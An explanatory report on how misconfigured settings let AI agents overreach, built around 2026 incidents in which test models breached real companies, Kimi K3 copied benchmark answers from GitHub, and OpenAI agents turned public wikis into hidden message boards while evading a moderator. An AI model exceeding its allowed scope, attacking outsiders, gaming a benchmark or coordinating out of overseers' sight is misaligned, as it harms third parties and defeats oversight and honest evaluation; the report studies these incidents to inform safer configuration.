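# Misconfiguration as a cause of AI agent incidents

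## How AI agents reach other systems, and what counts as a misconfiguration

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a command line, a browser or a company's software interfaces. People use agents to write and run code, maintain websites, deal with customers and test the security of computer networks. For each job, somebody has to decide which programs the agent may start, which accounts it may use and which networks it can reach, then enter those decisions as settings. A misconfiguration is an error in these settings. It can give an agent more access than anyone intended, allowing it to alter or damage a stranger's systems without breaking through any barrier. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google got into real companies' systems during security tests, in most cases because machines that should have been offline had working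 internet connections, as techtrenches.dev's *How Four AI Labs Breached Nine Real Companies* recounts.

Engineers have used the word "misconfigured" for servers and databases for decades. It is harder to apply to agents, partly because some of an agent's settings are English sentences, and partly because an agent, unlike a database, chooses what to try next.

### From a line of text to someone else's server

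A language model produces only text. Suppose a small publisher has an agent that corrects the descriptions of its books on a distributor's website. The model reads a listing, finds a spelling mistake and writes a short structured request containing the name of a tool, the number of the book and the corrected sentence. The request does not change the listing by itself.

The request goes to the harness, the software that gives the model a prompt and tools and carries out its actions. The harness checks whether the tool is on the agent's list and whether a person has to approve the call, then runs the tool. The tool is an ordinary program that turns the request into a message to the distributor's server and attaches a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves to a system that its holder may act.

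Many agents run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what their actions can affect. A firewall or similar filter decides which outgoing traffic, called egress, may leave the sandbox. The strictest rule is an allowlist, which blocks every destination it doesn't name. If the message passes, the distributor's server checks the token, changes the listing and sends back a text reply. The harness adds this reply to what the model reads, and the model writes its next request. A run, which is one complete attempt at a task, may repeat this loop hundreds of times.

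Each step has its own setting, and each setting can be too generous.

| Step | Setting that governs it | A value that is too wide for the publisher's job |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes a request | Instructions in the prompt | "Correct any error in the listing" |
| Harness accepts it | Tool list and approval rule | A full command line, with no approval |
| Tool builds the message | Fields and addresses the tool accepts | Any field of any listing |
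| Credential goes with it | Rights and lifetime of the token | Prices and deletions as well as descriptions |
| Network carries it | Egress rules | Any address on the internet |
| Server acts on it | The distributor's own access rules | Any publisher's token works on any book |

Agents' routes to other systems are rarely as simple as the table shows. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, models an agent as four parts: a model, its tools, the environment they run in and the authority available there. Goel points out that tools pick up authority from the environment that no one granted to the agent. If a cloud key is in the machine's memory, every command the agent runs can use it. An agent can also gain access through a second system. Goel gives the example of an agent in a closed sandbox that is allowed to start an automated build pipeline. The pipeline runs elsewhere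 with credentials for live systems, so the agent can do things there that its sandbox would never allow.

An agent's reach therefore depends on several settings together, and checking them one at a time can mislead. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026), by Salomon, Shaked and Noga of the company Bluebear Security, describes an anonymised case. Three developers had switched off the approval prompts on their coding agents because the prompts slowed them down. The same machines held credentials that reached production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents deleted tables in those databases. The tables were temporary, the deletions were authorised and the company lost nothing, but no control in place could have distinguished a temporary table from a vital one. Neither the missing approval nor the credential would have been alarming alone. The underlying records are confidential,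 so the case illustrates the mechanism but does not show how common it is.

### Three scopes and a definition

An agent's scope can be defined in three ways. The *intended scope* is the systems and actions that the people responsible for the agent meant to allow. The *stated scope* is where and how the agent may act according to its instructions. The *enforced scope* is what the network, permissions and credentials actually let it do.

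The publisher wants its agent to correct descriptions and leave prices alone. Suppose the prompt states that rule but the token also allows price changes. The stated scope then matches the intention, but the enforced scope is too wide, so only the model's compliance with the prompt protects the prices.

The prompt can also be wrong when the token is right. For example, someone might copy the prompt from an older job, including an instruction to correct any error the agent finds. The agent tries to change a price, and the server rejects the request. This does no harm and probably nobody investigates, so the faulty instruction is still there when a colleague swaps in a broader token the next month. The prompt then instructs the agent to make changes the publisher didn't want, and the token permits them. This may be the worst of the combinations, because the agent meets no refusal or contradiction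 that might make it stop.

A misconfiguration is a setting that makes the enforced or stated scope differ from the intended scope while the software works as written. The enforced or stated scope can be too broad or too narrow. When a token's scope is too narrow, the agent usually just fails and somebody corrects the setting.

The definition depends heavily on intention, which people often leave vague. Salomon and colleagues sensibly have reviewers assemble a "mandate" from evidence such as instructions, tickets, company policy and approved exceptions. This evidence may support an action, contradict it or leave the matter unknown. Unknown cases need a review before anyone declares a violation.

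A second difficulty, which computer scientists met long before AI agents, is that a computer system cannot express every rule an organisation might want. *We Have Met the Enemy and He Is Us* (Bishop, Engle and colleagues, 2008) studied the threat that employees pose to their own organisations, using a hierarchy of four policies. The ideal policy takes account of who is acting and why. The feasible policy is as much of the ideal as a computer system can express. The configured policy is what administrators have actually set, and the last level is what is possible on the machine once someone exploits its flaws. A misconfiguration is a gap between the feasible and the configured policy. The gap between the ideal and the feasible policy is different, because no setting can close it. For example, a hospital's system can record that an account opened a patient's record, but it cannot detect whether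 the reader wants to treat the patient or sell the data.

An agent's operators face the same limit. The publisher may want the agent to change descriptions only where there is a real mistake, but no token can restrict it to those cases. If every shortfall of this sort counted as a misconfiguration, every agent would always be misconfigured and the term would be useless. Under the definition, therefore, a setting *makes* the scopes differ only if another available value would have brought them closer together.

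The newsletter techtrenches.dev describes a real case that meets this test. Its author let a coding agent publish changes to a shared code repository. After the agent once published unasked, he wrote a rule in capitals, in a file it reads at the start of each session, against publishing without explicit instruction. The agent did it again. The author blames himself because he had given the agent permission to publish and relied on a written rule to stop it. Withholding that permission or requiring approval before each use would have closed the gap, because permissions limit what an agent can do, while instructions only influence its behavior.

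### The same idea in ordinary software

OWASP, a non-profit that ranks the security risks of web applications, already had a category called "Security Misconfiguration" in 2010, according to MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses. The category rose from fifth place to second in the current edition of OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025). OWASP attributes the rise to software makers leaving more and more of an application's behaviour to configuration. The category covers needless services and privileges, unchanged default passwords, and badly set permissions on cloud storage, according to the text reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Security Misconfiguration*. The ranking is easier to rely on than the percentages, because OWASP's introduction and the reproduced text conflict as worded. The introduction reports that 3.00% of tested applications had at least one weakness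 in the category, but in the reproduced text 3.00% is an average incidence and every tested application had some misconfiguration.

The most useful evidence on causes comes from *Rethinking Software Misconfigurations in the Real World* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a study of 772 real cases from support forums and mailing lists. The study excluded bugs in the software itself and kept only problems that a configuration change could solve. In 272 cases, a program could not reach a resource it needed, for example because the configured file or address did not exist or a firewall blocked access. In another 171, the configuration broke one of the software's rules, such as its syntax, and in 100, components were missing or incompatible. In the remaining 229, users had misunderstood what a setting meant.

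These complaints came from people whose software had stopped working or was misbehaving, which limits what they show about agents. The examples in Liu and colleagues' subtype for access problems are of software that was denied access. An agent with too much access still works, so nobody writes to a forum about it. *An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems* (Yin, Ma and colleagues, 2011) examined 546 misconfigurations and found that only 38.1% to 53.7% of wrong parameter values, depending on the system, broke a format or rule. The others were legal values that did the wrong thing, which suggests that a simple automatic check would miss many errors. The study also found that 21.7% to 57.3% of the misconfigurations involved settings outside the system under study, some of them on other machines. Both findings apply to the publisher's agent, whose token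 is valid and whose settings are spread across a prompt, a harness, a firewall and another company's server.

### Other ways to get the same damage

Suppose the prices on the distributor's site are wrong, and the log shows that the publisher's agent changed them. A misconfigured token is one of several possible explanations, and each needs a different fix.

If the distributor's server has a bug that skips the check on the token's rights, that is a software vulnerability, and the distributor has to patch it. NIST's glossary entry *misconfiguration* notes that the US standards institute generally counts configuration issues as vulnerabilities too, although one of its testing programmes reserves "vulnerability" for software flaws. The narrower usage is more helpful with agents because a product flaw gets a fix from the maker, whereas there is no maker to send a fix when every component behaves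 as documented and only the combination is dangerous. Product flaws also get an entry in a public register, the CVE list. Salomon and colleagues mention two such entries for coding agents, one in Claude Code and one in the editor Zed. A single incident can involve both causes, since an agent that leaves its test environment through an open connection may then exploit a flaw in somebody else's website.

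A stranger may also have hidden a sentence in a book description telling any AI that reads it to cut prices. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The agent's settings determine how much such an instruction can achieve. Goel tested planted instructions and excess capability separately, running each scenario ten times with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The agent followed instructions planted in files in 90% of runs. In another scenario, it used the command line in 40% of runs for a job that needed only reading and writing files. Ten runs are too few for exact rates, but they show that an agent can use excess capability even when no one is attacking it.

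Perhaps an employee told the agent to lower a rival author's price. That would be deliberate misuse, which can happen even when every setting is correct. NIST's *Software Features and Inherent Risks* classifies feature misuse separately from software flaws and configuration vulnerabilities, because the abuser exploits the trust that a feature depends on.

Misalignment, a model's tendency to act in ways its developers and operators would not endorse, is harder to separate from misconfiguration. For example, a misaligned agent with a clear rule against changing prices might look for a way around the rule to finish the job sooner. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that OpenAI attributed one of its 2026 incidents, in which agents worked around restrictions, to misaligned behaviour, while Google, Meta and Anthropic traced theirs to misconfigured tests. An incident can have both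 causes, as when a model disregards its instructions and changes prices using a token with overly broad permissions.

Finally, the publisher may have wanted the agent to set prices and never considered that it might set one to zero. In that case the setting matches what the operators intended, but the intention itself was a mistake, which makes it an unsafe choice. Anthropic seems to have made such a choice when it deliberately ran internal tests on the live internet and its agents exploited flaws in public websites, as UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests* reports. An unsafe choice can't be fixed the way a misconfiguration can, by correcting the setting to match the intention.

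### Three hard cases

Leaving a default unchanged can be a misconfiguration. In this case, the distributor issues every token with full rights unless the customer ticks a box, and the publisher never opened that page. This counts because the definition compares the intended scope with the actual one, regardless of who set it. That is consistent with older practice, since OWASP lists unchanged default accounts as a misconfiguration. *Too Many Knobs* (Wilson, 2016) summarises research by Tianyin Xu and colleagues in which up to 53.3% of configuration errors came from users who wrongly kept a default value. The case is doubtful only if the publisher had no view about prices, because the intended scope is then unknown and the publisher should be asked.

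The publisher's token has always opened the distributor's ordering system as well, but the first model never managed to use that system's clumsy interface. The model that replaced it places an order on the second day. The token's enforced scope did not change between the two models. It was too broad from the start, and the fault went unnoticed because the first model was too weak to use the extra access.

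The verdict changes if the publisher knew about the ordering system and accepted the risk because the model could not use it. That was an unsafe choice, and the reason for it would no longer hold once a model could use the system. Settings can also become wrong without being changed, because the intention behind them has changed. Bishop and colleagues give the example of an employee who leaves the company and keeps a working account. Anthropic acknowledges a version of the capability problem in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A cyber range, a simulated network for practising or testing attacks, can look low-risk when everything inside it is fictional, and Anthropic concludes that developers have to revise such threat models as capabilities advance. In practice, this means treating a change of model as a change of configuration, even if nobody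 edits any permissions.

*A correct setting with a false description.* After a trial period, the publisher deliberately connects the agent to the live site with the correct permissions. But the prompt still contains a line from the trial describing the site as a practice copy that customers cannot see. The agent deletes a listing to find out how deletion works. In ordinary software, a wrong comment in a configuration file has no effect because the program ignores comments. A model acts on everything in its prompt, so the outdated line works as a setting, and the definition of misconfiguration has to cover it.

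A false description does the most damage when the task itself is an attack. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the player must break into a designated machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told its models in such exercises that they had no internet access. The company intended this, but the network did give them access, which is the reverse of the publisher's mistake.

### Why an agent uses a gap that people would miss

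Most people never discover that their access is too broad, because they do a job the usual way and, when blocked, ask a colleague or give up. An agent that meets an error tends to read it and try something else. Anthropic found that in one of the 2026 incidents, a research model that could not reach its fictional target scanned roughly 9,000 others.

Repetition matters as much as persistence. If an agent has a chance *p* of using a particular gap in one run, and the runs are independent, the chance that it uses the gap at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in 10,000, a developer who watches a handful of runs will almost certainly not see it happen, but the chance that it happens at least once in 50,000 runs is above 99%.

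*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents use an obvious gap in their restrictions. Its 286 tasks are based on 44 documented cases of agents overstepping their instructions, and each task deliberately leaves the forbidden action technically possible. In one, the user asks for help with a programming error and allows the agent to consult a forum, and the agent posts the user's confidential code there. Agents went beyond their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs with four models. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, harness and reasoning effort, though more reasoning made almost no difference overall. In matched comparisons, agents overstepped more often under everyday pressures (23.5%) than under malicious injected instructions (17.6%).

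The tasks are based on cases in which an agent had already misbehaved, and they put the agent under pressure, so the one-in-five rate does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. It does suggest that agents may use excess permissions even when no attacker is involved.

An agent that searches persistently for unsecured systems differs from the criminals who have scanned the internet for them for decades, because it starts inside, with a valid token and a job its operators gave it. Criminals usually start outside, and defenders build their firewalls and alarms with that in mind. The agent is closer to the insiders whom Bishop and colleagues studied, who need access to do their work, so an organisation cannot protect itself simply by refusing access.

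## Network access left open by mistake

AI developers have to let a new model attempt a cyberattack to find out whether it could carry one out. They do this before release, on simulated networks of invented companies, and often hire outside firms to build the networks. One such firm, Irregular, ran the tests in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached outside organisations over connections left open by mistake. The four companies disclosed these incidents between July and September 2026.

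### How the tests worked

Griffin and Metz, in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, describe Irregular as one of a new generation of AI security start-ups. The company, formerly Pattern Labs, was founded in 2023 and is based in Tel Aviv.

One assessment by Irregular involves thousands of simulated attacks, according to the company's *Addressing Recent Incidents* (August 2026). Irregular tests at least two models, the one awaiting release and another for comparison, and usually has 48 to 72 hours to finish. The trouble arose in one of its most sophisticated sets of tests, in which a model has to plan and carry out a multistage attack. In one exercise, the model helps a malicious employee of a medium-sized company obtain sensitive data. It has to survey the company's systems, find private keys, extract records from a production database (one that a live service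 depends on) and try to avoid detection.

Developers switch off some safeguards for these tests, because released models come with filters that block most hacking requests and would hide what the model can do. Anthropic's models kept their safety training but ran without the filters, so keeping the attacks inside the exercise depended heavily on how the network was configured.

Some of Irregular's tests deliberately include controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet too. Anthropic and OpenAI expected the tests described here to be cut off from the internet, and the prompts stated that the models had no access, but the connection was live. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, while Meta attributed it to a misconfiguration by Irregular alone.

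Nobody noticed the incidents for months. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a different incident, in which its models had exploited an unknown software flaw to leave a test environment and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 July Anthropic began searching its own test records and stopped all its cyber evaluations. It had identified three incidents by 24 July, informed Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its findings on 30 July. In August a fourth incident turned up in transcripts that the search had missed.

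Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) covers all four cases and corrects parts of the July account. The cases comprise seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. They are by far the best documented of the incidents. Public information about the other three companies' models comes mostly from short statements and press reports.

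### An invented company with a real namesake

Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company in the malicious-employee exercise. They normally check that such names don't belong to an existing company or website, but this time they missed a little-known site whose domain matched. The instructions gave the model both the fictional company's name and the target's internal addresses.

In a sealed network, a mistake like this has no consequences, because the name can lead only to machines the builders put there. If the network is open, the same name can also lead to the real site. In the vast majority of runs, the models stayed with the internal addresses.

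Claude Opus 4.7 left the simulated environment in four runs. Its task was to break into the fictional company's chat application and find the name of a particular user, which was the flag. Anthropic wrote in July that the model had difficulty reaching its simulated target. The September timeline of the run that Anthropic examined most closely shows that the model attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without finding the flag. It then searched for anything else that belonged to the company and found a real business with a nearly identical name and a live web application.

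The model attacked the application almost at once. About 25 actions after its first attack, it was downloading all the users' email addresses, and it noted 433 of them in its written reasoning. It then read user data, collected secrets and chat histories, and deleted one user's account. It had already described the site as real in its reasoning, but it stopped only when the company's server no longer responded. The other three runs were largely similar. In July, Anthropic judged this the most serious impact it had found, because the four runs had extracted credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of production data.

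OpenAI learned of its own case from Irregular on 29 July. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported that a fictional target's name had matched a real domain and that its model had exploited the real website through what appeared to be a basic vulnerability. The model also found credentials and used them to operate the site. Irregular had identified no impact beyond the site's own data, though its audit was still under way. OpenAI did not name the model or describe how the attack ended.

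On 5 August, a Meta spokesperson confirmed that one of the company's models had exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service after Irregular inadvertently gave it internet access. The model was Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta had recently released. Gold (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, relays a report by The Information that the model also made changes to the hacked company's internal system. This detail comes only from the press. A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) describes the test as a capture-the-flag exercise, but that description comes from news reports and is not independent evidence. Meta promised a full retrospective once it had the facts. It did not say in its statement whether a shared name had misled the model or what ended the attack.

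*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the Google incidents took place in May and that Google confirmed them on 18 September. Irregular had told Google about them in late July. According to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, Google had decided that incidents without damage did not need publicity, and it confirmed these only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. Google said it had informed the three companies and federal authorities.

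Most of the details of what Google's model, Gemini, did come from the Journal's report. The fictional target again had the same name as a real company. In the first run, Gemini guessed passwords until it got into the real company's service. In two later runs, it searched for the name online, came across other companies' login details in public code repositories, and used them to get in. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* adds that the model was not Google's latest. Google says that Gemini stopped in all three runs once it recognised that the companies were real. If so, that is the best behaviour in any of the namesake cases, but the only evidence for it is Google's statement.

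Several of these attacks may have hit the same victim. Irregular writes that different models targeted the domain a limited number of times and that the incident involved "a few" of its customers. An unnamed source told Griffin and Metz that OpenAI's breach came in the same evaluation as Anthropic's. Opus 4.7 also found accounts on the real site with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left there. Irregular's post gives no total number of breached companies, and the nine in the headline of techtrenches.dev's account may include one small business more than once.

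How Irregular missed the match is also unclear. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who found three incompatible explanations in the company's post: human oversight, an obscure domain that its check did not pick up, and the fact that people keep registering new domains after a test is finished. Woodward points out that Irregular's proposal to check names again before each run directly addresses only the last of these. This seems slightly harsh, since a second check can also catch what the first one missed, though repeating the check won't help if the domain was too obscure for Irregular's method to find.

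### Targets that disappeared

The model lost its target and looked for a replacement in two of the other Anthropic cases, none of which depended on a shared company name.

One of the four cases involved an internal research model that Anthropic considers roughly as capable as Mythos 5. The model reached its targets through a gateway and was working on the exercise as intended, but the test environment automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours. This time limit was questionable because runs in the four cases took up to 34 hours of active work, so a slow attempt could outlast its target. Nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that the model was told about the shutdown.

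After nearly 500 actions, the model discovered that its target was dead. It had no direct internet connection, but the exercise's target machines did, and it could route its traffic through them. It spent a long time testing whether it had reached the real internet and wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica. It then scanned the network addresses around its old target and found machines belonging to outsiders, which it mistook for the targets of other competitors in the exercise. In a public cloud, where companies rent computers from a provider, neighboring addresses may belong to unrelated customers.

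Anthropic has reported no harm to most of the roughly 9,000 targets the model scanned. The model tried to break into several neighbouring systems and got into one, where it used exposed credentials to gain access, downloaded files and installed a script for controlling the machine remotely. The September assessment first stated that it had penetrated several systems, which Anthropic corrected a day later. About 200 actions after the break-in was complete, the model named a real company in its reasoning and declared it out of scope, and the attack stopped. Anthropic's later replays of that moment suggest that this was partly luck.

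The fourth case, from January 2026, is the earliest. It involved a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, a version saved partway through the model's development. The model gave its target machine a network address that conflicted with another machine's, so it could no longer connect to the target and the exercise became impossible to solve.

The model then recognised the problem and sensibly tried to abort the task with a command, but the command failed because of a misconfiguration in Anthropic's own harness. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. Between these attempts, it looked for permitted ways back to the target, found none, and began exploring. It found the same route to the internet as the internal research model and used it to enter a third party's machine. A password in a file on that machine gave it administrator rights. It collected more credentials, changed settings to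 make the machine easier to access, and read personal information about one individual. The run ended only when the model had used up its token budget, the limit on how much text it could process.

Giving an agent too few permissions is usually harmless, but here a missing permission made matters worse. The agent could not abort the exercise, and nobody knew that its network access was open. When Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run with an instruction that let it end an impossible task without penalty, the model gave up every time within four turns of finding that its target was down. This makes it plausible that a working abort command would have prevented the January case, but doesn't prove it, because the replay used only one transcript and a different model from the one in that case.

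### A package that nobody had registered

Claude Mythos 5 went onto the internet because its plan of attack required internet access. It still had its target, and there was no namesake it could have mistaken for that target.

Programmers usually install ready-made packages rather than write all their own code. Most Python packages come from PyPI, a public registry where almost anyone can register a new name. In the exercise, Mythos 5 found set-up instructions that told the fictional company's developers to install a PyPI package that did not exist. The model recognised that if it registered the missing name and published malicious code under it, the target would install the code and hand over its credentials. Anthropic considers it plausible, but is not sure, that the exercise's designers intended this solution. It would have been legitimate on a sealed network with an imitation registry.

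The model had reached the internet by about its thirtieth action, with credentials it found inside the exercise. It needed more than 1,300 further actions to get its package onto PyPI. Registration required an email address, and the first email providers it tried required a phone number. The model looked for ways to pay for a phone number by trying credentials for payment services and searching for cryptocurrency, but it failed. Eventually it found a free, disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked, opened an account and published three versions of the package.

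PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic now believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. The number is less alarming because these systems are built to handle hostile code. However, one scanner leaked its credentials while installing the package, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the security company's live database. The company had no connection to the exercise, and the model had not chosen it as a target. The run timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package.

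This case has some outside confirmation. Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter, reports that a researcher known as Boyd had identified the package from public evidence. Boyd belongs to a group that looks for traces of AI agents on the open web. He dated his notes to about early August, a month before Anthropic's detailed assessment appeared.

In the Opus 4.7 runs, a company that Irregular had invented turned out to exist. Checking that the fictional name had no real owner would have prevented that problem. The same check would not have caught the package name here, because the package did not exist until the model created it, and the attack relied on the name being free.

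### The common sequence

Most of the cases follow the same pattern. The network has an unintended way out, and the model either cannot complete the exercise using its intended target or learns of a real organisation with the target's name. It then searches beyond the exercise, finds a real system with weak protection, and gets in.

| Case | Way out | Reason for going outside | Weakness on the real side | How the attack ended |
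|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, four runs | Direct connection | No flag found; real namesake | Basic security flaws | Company's server stopped responding |
| Mythos 5 | Credentials found in the exercise | Plan relied on a public registry | Scanner leaked credentials | Run timed out |
| Internal research model | Through the target machines | Target shut down automatically | Exposed credentials | Model stopped |
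| Early Opus 4.6 | Through the target machines | Model had cut off its own target | Password in a file | Token budget ran out |
| OpenAI | Open connection | Real namesake | Basic vulnerability | Not public |
| Meta | Open connection | Not public | Unspecified vulnerability | Not public |
| Google, three runs (mostly press reports) | Open connection | Real namesake | Guessable password; published logins | Model stopped, according to Google |

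An open connection to the internet is the only step that is certain in every case, though it took different forms. Opus 4.7's own environment had a direct connection, which somebody could have found by trying to load a public web page from it. The same check from the internal research model's starting point would probably have failed and given false reassurance, because the open connection belonged to the machines it was attacking. In an exercise like this, the model is invited to take over other machines, so it can also reach whatever those machines can reach.

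The Mythos 5 case lacked the second step, and its third step was unusual. The model searched for email services and phone numbers, and the victim came to it by installing the package. Meta's case probably belongs with the namesakes, because Irregular told Gold that it was the "exact same" environment issue that Anthropic had disclosed. But Anthropic disclosed three different scenarios, so it is not certain which one Meta's model was in.

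The real systems in nearly every row were weakly protected, partly because of how the cases came to light. If a model had reached the internet and encountered only well-defended systems, there would have been no breach to disclose. Still, the techniques were basic. Irregular writes that the real domain lacked several common security practices and that most leading models could easily exploit it. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the intrusions.

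Irregular, OpenAI and Anthropic agree that the models did not have to break out of a sandbox in any of these cases, so headlines saying that they "escaped" are misleading. Mythos 5 comes closest to an exception because it needed credentials to reach the internet, but finding and using credentials was part of the game it had been set. The only barriers the models broke belonged to outside companies. In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, the models used a previously unknown flaw to get out of the sandbox.

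No alarm or human operator ended the runs that Anthropic describes. The internal research model stopped on its own, and the other runs ended when a victim's server failed, a timer expired or a budget ran out. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew at the time that the connection was open.

The rarity of the behaviour helps explain why nobody saw it. Irregular puts it at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Anthropic's July figures were six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Both rates are averages over many tests, and the rate in the namesake exercise alone was presumably higher. At one in 10,000, an assessment of 3,000 independent runs would have about a 26% chance of producing at least one intrusion, and a reviewer would have to read the right part of the right transcript to catch it. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied, the model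 first contacted the real company after more than 1,800 uneventful actions.

The namesake cases involved both a poorly chosen name and an open network, but the open network was the more important mistake. A better name would have protected the business that Opus 4.7 attacked, and probably OpenAI's and Google's victims, but not the security company, the neighbour in the cloud or the third party in the January case. A closed network would have protected them all, and Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have occurred with the isolation it had intended.

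Irregular has cut off all internet access for the models it tests and will not restore it until it has a new process for containing them, according to an unnamed source in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that blocking access in tests was a matter of "basic control measures". He is surely right about tests that are meant to be offline. But Irregular still maintains that some evaluations need controlled internet access to be realistic, and a blanket block does not suit those.

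## Network access granted on purpose but too widely

Many agents cannot do their work offline. A coding agent has to install the packages its program depends on, a research agent has to look things up, and an agent in a simulated attack may need to download the same tools a human attacker would. Their operators therefore give them network access on purpose, but it is hard to limit that access to what the job requires.

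Nearly every network permission lets an agent do more than its operator intended, because network rules are crude. An operator who wants to let an agent download a compiler has to write that permission in terms of a website name, a type of request or a port number. Encryption hides the contents of most web traffic, so a simple firewall can identify the site an agent contacts but not the page it opens or the data it sends. In the terms of Bishop and colleagues, the feasible policy is coarser than the ideal one.

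### A site that hosts the software and the answers

In August 2026 the US start-up Frontier Security described a test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that anyone can download and run, on defensive security tasks. According to *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026), the sandbox allowed some outgoing traffic, including connections to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Exceptions for GitHub are common because so much software comes from there, but the official repository for the benchmark used in the test was also on GitHub and contained the solutions.

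Instead of solving its task, Kimi K3 probed the network and found that GitHub still worked, although the sandbox blocked most other websites. It then copied the benchmark's repository and read the solution from its own disk, according to the passage of Frontier's report quoted in Security Affairs' *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark*. This harmed no outsider, but it spoiled the measurement. Ticong points out that a high score in such a test may reflect a model's ability to find the open path rather than its skill in security.

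According to The Next Web (2026), Frontier advises blocking network access by default, allowing as few connections as possible and auditing what the model actually did. The first two measures would not necessarily have helped here, because the sandbox already blocked most of the web and many engineers would put GitHub on even a very short allowlist. A rule that names only the site cannot allow the repository with the tools and block the one with the answers. To provide only the tools, an operator has to copy them into the sandbox beforehand or use a filter that can inspect the full address of each request. The audit is more useful, because the record of the run shows the model copying the answers, whereas the score alone looks like success.

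### Reading that can also write

Some operators try to limit what an agent does on the web by restricting the types of request it can send. A browser normally sends a GET request to fetch a page and a POST request to submit a form. By convention, a GET request changes nothing on the server. A proxy, a server that relays the agent's requests and can refuse some, might therefore pass only GET requests so that the agent can read the web but not write to it.

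OpenAI seems to have relied on the convention that GET requests only read pages when it gave a large number of agents what looks like a web research benchmark in the spring of 2026. The programmer Simon Willison studied messages that the agents left behind. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026), he concludes that OpenAI's proxy allowed only GET requests, except to a few approved sites. But websites do not have to follow the convention. Some wiki software from the early 2000s accepts edits sent as ordinary page requests, so any agent that could read such a wiki could also change it.

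The agents discovered this and turned DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers, into a message board. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents first posted there on 24 May, and a human moderator cleaned up on 2 June. Activity rose sharply on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits in a week. When the agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ". The edits stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI had intervened, but there was a last burst on 1 and 2 July. Willison thinks the agents had a time limit and left each other answers to save time.

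The researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen reconstructed these events from the wiki's edit history and found roughly 17,000 posts. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that the agents signed the posts with 3,700 different names and that some posts discussed ways to attack the wiki and impersonate its moderators. The researchers acknowledge gaps in their knowledge of what the agents did, but OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used wikis as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). The proxy explanation is Willison's inference, but it fits the evidence well.

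OpenAI said it had not disclosed the episode earlier because it did not amount to a security incident, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. This is right in the narrow sense that the agents did not have to break into DSEwiki, which was open to public edits, as Fortune (2026) notes. But they were writing to the web when they should only have been reading it, a volunteer had to clean up after them, and the shared answers undermined the test. The same researchers soon found traces of agents on other websites. Byrd told Fortune (2026) that the agents had tried "a variety of venues".

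An agent that can only read can still burden a site, because restricting the type of request does not limit the number. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited wikis, attacked a public note-taking tool and sent millions of requests to the foundation's servers (Januschewsky, 2026, *Wikimedia und OpenAI-Agenten*). A research agent needs perhaps a few hundred pages to answer a question, so a cap on requests per site would barely hinder it and would protect the people who run the site.

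### Services that pass things on

A permitted service can also connect an agent to places that its operators never put on an allowlist. Goel's example was an agent that could start a build pipeline with more access than the agent itself had. Services that store files or software are a more common route, because one agent may be able to fetch what another has put there. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, in May 2026 the company's agents used Artifactory, an internal service for software packages, to communicate with one another in ways the company had not expected.

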